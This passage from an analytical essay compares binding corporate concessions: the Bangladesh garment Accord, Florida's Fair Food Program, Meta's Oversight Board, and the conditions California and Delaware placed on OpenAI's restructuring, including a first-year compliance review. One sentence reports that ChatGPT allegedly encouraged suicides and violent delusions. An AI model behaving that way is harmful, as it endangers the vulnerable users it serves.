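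The cases nevertheless changed how companies read the contract. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* quotes lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills, who warned companies to note its "potentially far-reaching impact" before signing the next version. Corporate lawyers have no reason to exaggerate the strength of a union's contract to their own clients, so this is good evidence that the duties were real. The drawback of real duties is that such a warning may persuade a company not to sign.

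### The factory owners' revolt

The factories were not parties to the Accord, so they could not enforce the clause on affordable repairs that should have protected them. Their customers required repairs that could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and owners complained that the same customers kept pushing for lower prices. Owners also resented foreign inspectors who could cut a factory off from some 200 brands at once. The complaint about costs has some force, because the brands had made a promise to the unions and passed much of the cost to the factories.

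Smart Jeans, a factory that the Accord had cut off, challenged the decision in court. The High Court in Dhaka ordered the Accord to close its Bangladesh office at the end of November 2018, although the brands and unions had just agreed to extend the Accord for three more years. After appeals and several extensions, the Accord and the manufacturers' association reached a deal in May 2019. A new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners hold a third of its board seats, and brands and unions share the rest.

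The 2018 contract anticipated a handover to a national regulator. It also added severance pay for workers whose factories closed because of the programme (Bangladesh Accord, *Signing the 2018 Accord*, 2020). But the council was not a party that could sue H&M, and the brands' legal duties were due to expire in 2021. Unions and campaigners had to fight for them again, and that August they won a new agreement for only 26 months.

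The current version, from 2023, runs for three years and then renews automatically for another three. The organisation, now called the International Accord, reports that 300 brands have signed, the most in its history. It says these brands buy from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Alliance closed in December 2018, and its members hired a local company to monitor their suppliers.

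Brands can still decline to sign. According to IndustriALL, more than 100 brands signed again when the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal in January 2026, but four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP, said they did not intend to. A contract binds a company only until it expires, so pressure is needed to get the company to sign each new one.

### Tomatoes in Florida

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, an organisation of Florida farmworkers, also put pressure on employers through their customers. Tomato growers said they could not raise pay because a few large buyers dictated prices. The Coalition boycotted Taco Bell for four years, until the chain's parent company agreed in 2005 to pay a penny more per pound and ensure the money reached the pickers. McDonald's and Burger King made similar agreements, but the growers' association threatened to fine any member that cooperated.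 The association held out until 2010, after which the Fair Food Program spread to most of Florida's tomato industry.

Each buyer signs a contract with the Coalition that requires it to pay the premium, which growers pass on to workers, and to stop buying from any grower that an independent monitor, the Fair Food Standards Council, suspends. Growers must provide shade and proper time clocks, and face suspension if they tolerate forced labour or sexual assault. The Council interviews at least half the workers at the farms it audits and answers a 24-hour complaints line. Workers learn their rights from other farmworkers, on paid time.

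This design fixes two weaknesses of factory audits. Workers can report a violation whenever it happens, so a grower gains little from behaving well only on inspection day. The penalty is also quick, because a suspended grower loses its largest customers without anyone having to win an arbitration first. However, most of the evidence on the programme's results comes from its own reports. The fast-food chain Wendy's and the supermarket chain Publix also refused to join for years.

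Walmart joined the Fair Food Program in January 2014, months after refusing the Bangladesh Accord, so it was evidently willing to sign some contracts with workers' organisations. A small premium on tomatoes is cheap and predictable, whereas a duty to make hundreds of buildings safe is neither. This suggests that critics may win a binding promise more easily if they can cap its cost.

### Meta's Oversight Board

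Buildings and farms are easier to inspect than decisions inside a technology company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in 2018 that it would create an independent check on its decisions, after years of criticism over hate speech, privacy and the removal of legitimate posts. This became the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that hears appeals from users. It began choosing cases in October 2020.

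Under the Oversight Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a single post unless doing so would break the law. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) give Meta seven days to restore or remove the post. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it does not have to follow them. It can also refuse the Board's requests for information on several grounds, including its own judgement that the Board does not reasonably need the information.

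Even the rulings are less binding than an Accord award. The charter names no court or arbitrator that could compel Meta to obey, and it gives users no right to sue if their posts stay down. Meta seems to have complied anyway. The Oversight Board reports in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that Meta has kept its promise to honour the rulings. Each ruling is a small burden on Meta, and anyone can see whether a post has been restored.

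Compliance with the recommendations is harder to measure. The review says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. A few months earlier, the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gave 74% of 317, but that figure also included work in progress and work that Meta said it was already doing. The latest figure, from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), is 80% of 326 as of 31 December 2025. That figure covers recommendations that Meta has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing", so a recommendation can count towards the 80% before Meta has decided whether to adopt it.

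A recommendation that Meta marks "complete" may also fall short of what the Board asked for. The Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking posts, access to its replacement within three weeks. The Board would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of those researchers and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. In a progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta described a new application portal, declined to share the list and marked the recommendation complete.

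Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations have had visible effects. After the Board argued that an Iranian protest slogan against Ayatollah Khamenei was political speech rather than a death threat, Meta allowed the slogan during the protests. Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29% across the accounts the Board measured. The Board can evidently change Meta's policy when Meta is willing.

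In January 2025, without involving the Board, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, among other things allowing users to call gay people mentally ill. Nothing in the charter required it to consult the Board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) notes that Meta gave no data on error rates. That April, in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board complained that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and made 17 recommendations.

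The Oversight Board recommended that Meta examine the risks of its new rules for gay and transgender people and report on them every six months. More than a year later, in June 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) still listed this recommendation as "Assessing Feasibility". The Board's binding rulings could not make up for this, because the Board judges posts by Meta's own policies and values. When Meta rewrites a policy, it also changes the standard for future rulings.

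Meta did consult the Oversight Board before expanding Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, outside the United States. In September 2026 it began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it hopes they will replace fact-checking. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the cautious testing but had not received the report it had requested on how Meta would judge each country's risks. In October the Oversight Board (2026) added that Meta had still not published metrics on how well it protects elections, which the Board had called for after Brazil's 2022 election.

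The Board also depends on Meta for funding. Meta cannot withdraw what it has put into the Board's trust, but it decides whether to add more. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* relays a report that the company considered ending its support in 2026. That May it committed another $13 million, enough to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

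### The working parts of a binding concession

These schemes failed at different points, and the failures suggest what a binding promise needs. Suppose Northmoor, the invented AI developer, promises critics, "We will test our models for biological risk."

The sentence needs to name a specific duty, or Northmoor can satisfy it with whatever it already does. A better version would list the tests, apply them to every model and make the company responsible for them. The Accord similarly covered all of a brand's suppliers, so a brand could not choose only its best factories for inspection. The duty also has to address the actual danger. The auditors at Rana Plaza may have completed their checklists correctly, but the building still collapsed.

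A *deadline* stops a company from claiming indefinitely that it is making progress. It has to be specific, such as "before any customer can use the model" rather than "as soon as feasible." Factories under the Accord missed many of their deadlines, but because the deadlines existed, Hepburn could count the late repairs and the unions had grounds for a claim. Meta set no date for assessing feasibility, so nobody can show that it is late.

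A breach can stay hidden if outsiders lack *access to information*. If only Northmoor holds the results, it can skip a test and say that all went well. Someone outside the company should be able to demand the records, and staff should be able to report problems safely, as Florida's tomato pickers can. The right to demand records is much weaker if the company can refuse requests it considers unnecessary.

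An *outside party entitled to enforce* the concession prevents the company from excusing its own breaches. That party also needs a reason to act. The garment unions had members working in the buildings, but a hospital chain that buys Northmoor's models might give up its testing clause for a discount. Finally, the enforcer needs enough money and expertise to pursue a case for a year or more.

A *penalty* keeps the company from treating a breach as a cheap option. If skipping the tests saves Northmoor $30 million, a $2 million fine still leaves it $28 million ahead. But a penalty can also be too harsh to use. Cutting off a factory may put its workers out of a job, so an inspector may hesitate to order it. Smaller penalties that grow with each missed date are easier to impose, and halting a single release can be more effective than threatening to close the company.

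*Funding* keeps a promise from failing for lack of money. The Fair Food premium helps growers pay for better treatment of workers, while factory owners in Bangladesh often had to find the money themselves. Inspectors also need a secure income of their own, because they have a reason to be lenient if Northmoor can decide each year whether to pay them.

Finally, *limits on cancellation* keep the company from waiting until attention fades and then withdrawing. Meta needs the agreement of the Board and its trustees to amend the Board's charter, but it can let the Board's funding run out. The brands that signed the Accord could not leave early, but their duties expired every few years, and a court in Dhaka nearly ended the inspections sooner. Northmoor's contract should renew automatically, bind anyone who buys the company, and end only with the enforcer's consent. It should also specify who takes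 over if a court or a government removes the inspector.

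## How objections to OpenAI's restructuring became enforceable conditions

OpenAI's agreement with California has no end date, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, which unions had to win again every few years because each version expired. OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. OpenAI and the attorney general made it on 27 October 2025, ten months after OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the attorney general with almost no say over its business. Delaware's attorney general published very similar terms the next day. Together, the two states' terms are the *restructuring conditions*.

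### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) points out that OpenAI's founding certificate made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose and barred private people from profiting from it. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash from donors, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk.

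By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit subsidiary to take investors' money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary through a company it wholly owned. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The OpenAI Charter also gained legal force that year, when it became part of a contract. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees and nonprofit lawyers, quotes this clause in a letter to the two attorneys general. Besides the mission, the Charter contains a "stop-and-assist" commitment. If a safety-conscious project that shares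 OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. He cited the nonprofit's control, its directors' legal duty to the mission, the board's majority of independent members and the limits on profit. He also said the nonprofit alone would govern any AGI OpenAI built.

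Six months later the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and the board reinstated him within days. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, then began writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It argued that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit and should lose that status, and that any business taking control of it should pay a separate charity for that control, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

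### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to turn the subsidiary into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a price that independent advisers judged fair, hire its own staff and support charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly because it needed far more capital than it had expected in 2019, and investors wanted conventional shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. That structure, which Altman had praised to the Senate, was designed to prevent the board from doing so.

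The PBC would have kept the mission as its stated public benefit, but its directors would only have had to balance that mission against other interests, as at any PBC. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a rich charity alongside it would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

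### The critics' case

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) describes the petition as a formal step that would require him to respond.

The coalition argued that OpenAI's early donations, inventions and research team belonged to a charitable trust. In its view, the 2019 restructuring had been lawful only because the nonprofit's board stayed in control, and the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman showed that it no longer could exercise that control. The coalition asked Bonta to sue, halt the proposed restructuring, value the charity's assets and move them to an independent nonprofit.

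On 17 April, Not For Private Gain sent an open letter to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, several law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. In their view, control of a leading AI company serves that purpose better than any sum of money could, so selling control at any price would betray it. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

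Not For Private Gain (2025) supported this argument with statements by OpenAI's leaders. Greg Brockman, its president, said in 2019 that the true mission was for AGI to go well, whether or not OpenAI built it. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. The letter asked the attorneys general to find out what had changed between Altman's Senate testimony and September 2024, when news of the restructuring broke.

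By the standards of Krebs and Jackson's model of rhetorical coercion, this was a good question because every available answer was awkward. If OpenAI said that investors had demanded the change, it would be admitting that money had overridden the mission. If it said that the safeguards had never mattered much, it would suggest that Altman had misled the senators. OpenAI could still argue that humanity would be better off if it won the race to AGI, but the signatories' answer was that the plan would remove OpenAI's legal duty to humanity, which was what most distinguished it from its rivals.

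The challengers wanted different things, however. Public Citizen would accept OpenAI becoming an ordinary business if it paid enough, and its co-president, Robert Weissman, estimated in October 2024 that control alone was worth at least $30 billion. EyesOnOpenAI wanted the assets under an independent board. Not For Private Gain wanted the existing nonprofit to keep control and thought no payment could make up for losing it. A settlement that satisfied one group could therefore disappoint the others.

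### How the attorneys general could block the deal

None of these groups could stop the restructuring, but Bonta and Jennings could ask a court to. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case that Not For Private Gain relied on, Delaware's supreme court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose.

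OpenAI's mission was vague, but it was still effective against a plan to end the charity's control, because OpenAI had to explain how giving up control would advance the mission. Bonta's office had started asking for explanations before the plan was public. It wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, citing the "irrevocably dedicated" clause and asking what the assets were worth and how OpenAI intended to transfer them.

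The legal case was uncertain. OpenAI was a Delaware corporation, so it could have disputed California's authority. EyesOnOpenAI argued that Delaware law covers internal matters such as bylaws, while California has the closer connection to assets that OpenAI built up there. The coalition also relied on health care precedents such as Blue Cross of California, which moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI objected that these cases depended on a statute that covers only health facilities. The attorneys general settled without testing these arguments in court.

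They did not need to be sure of winning, because OpenAI had a deadline. Fortune reported that it had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive the full $40 billion from a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A lawsuit could have lasted past that date even if OpenAI eventually won.

### The reversal and OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's announcement on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control left much undecided. Board chair Bret Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be its own board members at first. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) report in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that he would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. The new plan also removed the limits on investors' profits. Altman explained in his letter to staff that the limits had made sense when one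 company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors.

A week later, Not For Private Gain explained why "control" might mean little. A controlling shareholder can elect directors but cannot make them put the mission first if the law requires them to balance it against profit. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same duty. The campaign therefore asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the PBC's founding certificate that placed the mission above every other interest.

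OpenAI's lawyers answered the EyesOnOpenAI petition on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They denied that OpenAI was converting a charity into a business, since the nonprofit would survive, control the PBC and own a large part of it. They also denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets, saying that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the subsidiary in 2019 in return for a financial interest that an independent valuation found to be of equal value. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a nonprofit whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser.

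They also argued that restructuring would serve the mission. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Competitors with no charitable purpose were spending tens of billions of dollars a year, and if OpenAI fell behind, the argument went, those competitors would own AGI. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changing it.

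The comparison with Mozilla is fair, because a charity can legally own a business. But the lawyers accused the petitioners of misconceptions about the nonprofit losing control, when the petition had accurately described the plan that OpenAI abandoned 26 days later. They also confirmed that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests, which was Not For Private Gain's main complaint. Their claim that the structure drove investors away is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told reporters ten days earlier. He said that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company", but that the new plan comfortably met OpenAI's needs.

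OpenAI never tried to renounce the mission. It argued only about what the mission required.

### The terms of October 2025

The negotiations lasted until October. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions, Bonta and Jennings began treating harm to its users as a matter of charity law. They wrote to OpenAI's board that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an analysis in Obsolete by a journalist who had followed the dispute for a year, quotes their letter.

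In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Most of the memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs set out what OpenAI agreed to in return.

Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's founding certificate to state that directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that might help amateurs make a biological weapon, and delaying its release by three months would cost $1 billion. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that cost against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not. They can still consider profit when they set prices, choose products or lobby against a law.

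Paragraphs 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which must remain a committee of the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 9 requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as the PBC's directors. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can halt a release even if the model passes the applicable risk thresholds. Without that power, OpenAI's managers could loosen a threshold and leave the committee with no grounds to object.

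The other main terms let the attorney general watch what OpenAI does and act on it.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Within a year, a second nonprofit director will serve only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI will choose an existing director, so the term brings in nobody new |
| 17 | The PBC will publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | What the report has to contain, beyond showing progress |
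| 18 | Members of a nonprofit board committee will be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter | Whether the public will learn anything from the meetings |
| 19 | The nonprofit will give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move out of California | The attorney general gets time to go to court, but no veto |
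| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court will resolve disputes | The penalty for a breach |
| 27 | The agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing | What happens if the law or OpenAI's business changes greatly |

The memorandum is binding, but it ranks as a contract on the ladder of concessions because no judge has entered it as a judgment. If OpenAI broke it, the attorney general would have to bring a case and prove the breach. But a public official whose job is to protect the charity's beneficiaries has less reason than a business customer to trade the terms away. Unlike the unions under the Bangladesh Accord, the challengers gained no right to enforce the terms.

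The Charter has a weaker status than before. According to Jennings's office, the PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, while California's memorandum requires the PBC only to publish the Charter as a description of those principles. The stop-and-assist commitment is not in the PBC's founding certificate, so it is hard to see how anyone could make OpenAI honour it. Altman has since published a new set of principles, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

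### Gains and losses

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with both the old structure and the 2024 plan. The table below draws mainly on that comparison.

| | Old structure, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes, in every decision | No, directors would balance them | Only in safety and security decisions |
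| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints and can remove directors, and approves safety decisions |
| Attorneys general's reach | Everything the nonprofit managed | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the agreed terms |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | No commitment | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
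| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The PBC, by default | The PBC, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, reportedly, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion, reportedly, or 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

The nonprofit did better on almost every point than it would have under the 2024 plan, but it lost the power it had under the old structure to manage the business, and with it the right to decide what happens to AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all, but the licence no longer has that exclusion.

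Much of the difference between the $130 billion stake and the $30 billion under discussion in January 2025 comes from a rise in OpenAI's valuation. As a share of the company, the stake grew from somewhere between 9% and 19% to 26%. The nonprofit also holds a *warrant*, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not published the number of shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for speed, when its safety committee may need to slow the company down.

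Whether the nonprofit did well financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI grows into an ordinary large company, the nonprofit's 26% stake is probably worth more than its old 2% plus a claim on profits above caps that investors might never reach. If OpenAI builds AGI, the nonprofit's loss could be enormous. Obsolete, using assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek, speculatively values a successful OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, or $309 billion. Its new stake of roughly 27% would be worth about $8 trillion if it weren't diluted.

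### Weak points in the conditions

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also serves on the PBC's board, which OpenAI defends as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The nonprofit can dismiss the PBC's directors, but this largely means that seven people can dismiss themselves. Paragraph 21 requires yearly training for them on their separate duties, but the PBC's own compliance officer helps to provide it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, thinks the overlap matters less than it seems, because the directors still owe a legal duty to the mission when they act for the nonprofit, and the attorneys general can enforce it. He is right in principle, but in practice an attorney general would have to show that a director with two loyalties had let the wrong one guide a decision.

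The rule on independent directors has a similar problem. Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its success. Obsolete counted these three and Altman, who is an employee, as plausibly not independent, out of eight directors on the PBC's board in October 2025. The board may still classify Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent.

Outsiders also do not know exactly what the SSC can do. The memorandum refers to a written decision of the nonprofit's board from September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The committee's approval right has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so the right might be weak if the committee had rarely refused anything before then. The attorney general does receive the contract that defines this right.

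Paragraph 2 of the memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint PBC directors, but not the sole power to remove them. Under the PBC's certificate, shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This is hard for now. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares, so Microsoft can block it by also voting its 27% against. Removal would become easier if new share issues shrank the nonprofit's stake.

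The nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it keeps its special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get the 21 days' notice in which to decide whether to sue.

### What produced the conditions

The attorneys general are the clearest cause of the October terms. Neither managers nor investors had any obvious reason to volunteer for quarterly meetings with California's attorney general or court supervision in San Francisco. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair acknowledged making several changes because of the talks, although he had reason to be polite about the talks.

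The campaigners' contribution is harder to determine. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the petition and the open letter, and her office says she was responding to news of the plan. She also hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, who could have identified the same problems. But some of the terms closely resemble what campaigners had asked for. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain requested a clause in the PBC's certificate that put the mission first, and in October the certificate contained one, limited to safety and security. The campaign had also pressed for the Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office later called one of the key concessions. This suggests the campaigners influenced the terms more than the decision to investigate. They may also have made it politically easier for two elected officials to press a company that employs thousands of people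 in California.

Musk's influence seems to have been mainly financial. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI called the bid a sham, but the offer made it harder to defend a stake of about $30 billion as a fair price for them. His lawsuit also kept the restructuring in court, with a trial due in 2026. Bonta's office refused to let him sue on the state's behalf, so he never gained the state's enforcement power.

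The bid may also have given OpenAI a reason of its own to keep the nonprofit in charge. That same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges in its statement. Nonprofit control was already useful to OpenAI's management before critics demanded it in April, which weakens the case that pressure alone produced the May reversal. But the takeover threat does not explain the safety clauses or the reporting duties, which offer no protection from a takeover.

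The investors' deadline gave the attorneys general leverage by making delay expensive, but it also let OpenAI present the restructuring as a matter of survival. OpenAI executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, while Altman later wrote that he had assured Bonta it would not leave. Bonta won a commitment to keep the headquarters in the state, which benefits California but has little to do with humanity at large.

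OpenAI at least partly met the demands about safety decisions, but rejected those that would have cost investors most, which were for keeping the profit caps, nonprofit ownership of AGI and the transfer of assets to an independent charity. Jennings had named the primacy of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control and its fair treatment in the deal as her three priorities, but not keeping the caps. The challengers' argument from the mission supported all these demands equally well, so OpenAI's response probably depended on what the enforcers were willing to insist on and what investors would accept.

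### Disagreement over the result

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan but maintained that the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told CalMatters that the deal envisages a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but that much depends on who sits on it (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*).

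Members of EyesOnOpenAI were much less satisfied. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest", and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said that the company still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

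Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. The outcome is clearly better than the 2024 plan, which gave nobody outside the company a way to enforce the mission in its business. It is formally weaker than the old structure, though that structure had already failed when the board tried to dismiss Altman. Weissman's criticism applies to both comparisons, since formal powers do little if the directors who hold them never use them.

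An independent charity would have removed the overlap between the boards, but its effect on safety would have depended on whether it received the special shares as well as money. If it received only money, it could have funded a great deal of good work, but OpenAI would have become an ordinary business not subject to charity law. The special shares would have let the charity appoint OpenAI's directors and dismiss them without dismissing its own. This arrangement would have been stronger than the one the attorneys general obtained, and far more threatening to OpenAI's managers and investors.

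The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has since asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project, which has a branch in the coalition. The clause that stops OpenAI from cancelling the agreement also binds Bonta. To reopen it without OpenAI's consent, he would probably have to show that the company had broken the terms or given his office false or incomplete information.

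## Whether the conditions on OpenAI worked in their first year

California Attorney General Bonta's grounds for reopening the agreement depend largely on whether OpenAI has kept it. When he announced the deal, he said it would ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that safety came first. A year later, hardly anyone outside the company could check whether safety had come first, though it was easy to confirm that OpenAI was still based in San Francisco.

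Everyone who has assessed the conditions has a stake in the answer. Not For Private Gain (2026), which had opposed the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. The review was written by five people who work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, two campaign groups that want the attorneys general to hold OpenAI to the terms. *OpenAI Report Card*, which marks the agreement's first anniversary, is harsher. It seems to come from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, because it describes the coalition's May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own. OpenAI has given its side in blog posts, an incident report and court testimony while preparing to sell shares to the public.

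### The conditions one by one

Not For Private Gain graded 20 conditions. It found OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight, which mostly meant that it had seen no sign of a breach but could not check. The table below updates these judgements to December 2026 and marks the verdict as unknown where outsiders cannot check a condition.

| Paragraph | Condition | Verdict | Reason |
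|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headquarters stay in California | Met | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
| 2 | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | Met | It still holds the special shares |
| 3, 4 | The PBC has the nonprofit's mission and publishes the Charter | Met | Both texts are public |
| 5, 6, 7 | Nonprofit directors' duties, charitable assets in California, nonprofit approval of major changes | Unknown | No sign of a breach |
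| 8 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Met on paper, unknown in practice | The clause is in the PBC's certificate, but the directors' reasons are private |
| 9 | A contract gives the SSC its approval right | Unknown | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| 10 | The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board but can attend its meetings | Partly confirmed | Kolter is not a PBC director, but his access to meetings is private |
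| 11 | The SSC can require safety measures and halt releases | Probably met | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| 12 | OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teenagers and others | Disputed | New protections, but also lawsuits and investigations |
| 13 | The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Unknown, with signs of a shortfall | No sign of any oversight staff |
| 14 | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Met on time | Paul Christiano joined in September |
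| 15 | Most PBC directors are independent | Depends on the definition | Most have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| 16 | Independent committees and conflict-of-interest rules | Unknown | OpenAI has not published the details |
| 17 | A public report at least once a year | Apparently unmet | No sign of a report by early December |
| 18, 21 | Meetings with the attorney general, training for directors | Unknown | Both take place in private |
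| 19 | 21 days' notice of certain major changes | Untested | No sign of such a change |

Paragraph 12 requires OpenAI only to continue its work on risks to teenagers and others, which it could hardly fail to do. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June, and *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its record on user safety, data practices and child protection. The attorneys general can act under their own states' laws without showing that OpenAI broke its agreement with California.

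The critics disagree about the mission. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from it during the restructuring. Fortune (2026) traces the change to a tax form released in November 2025, which omitted the word "safely" found in earlier filings. Not For Private Gain counts the condition on the mission as met because OpenAI has not changed the mission since the restructuring. That is a reasonable reading, since the tax form covered 2024. But critics can no longer quote the word "safely" from the mission, and now depend more on paragraph 8.

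### A new director

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. OpenAI had three months left to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but it put both men on both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board only.

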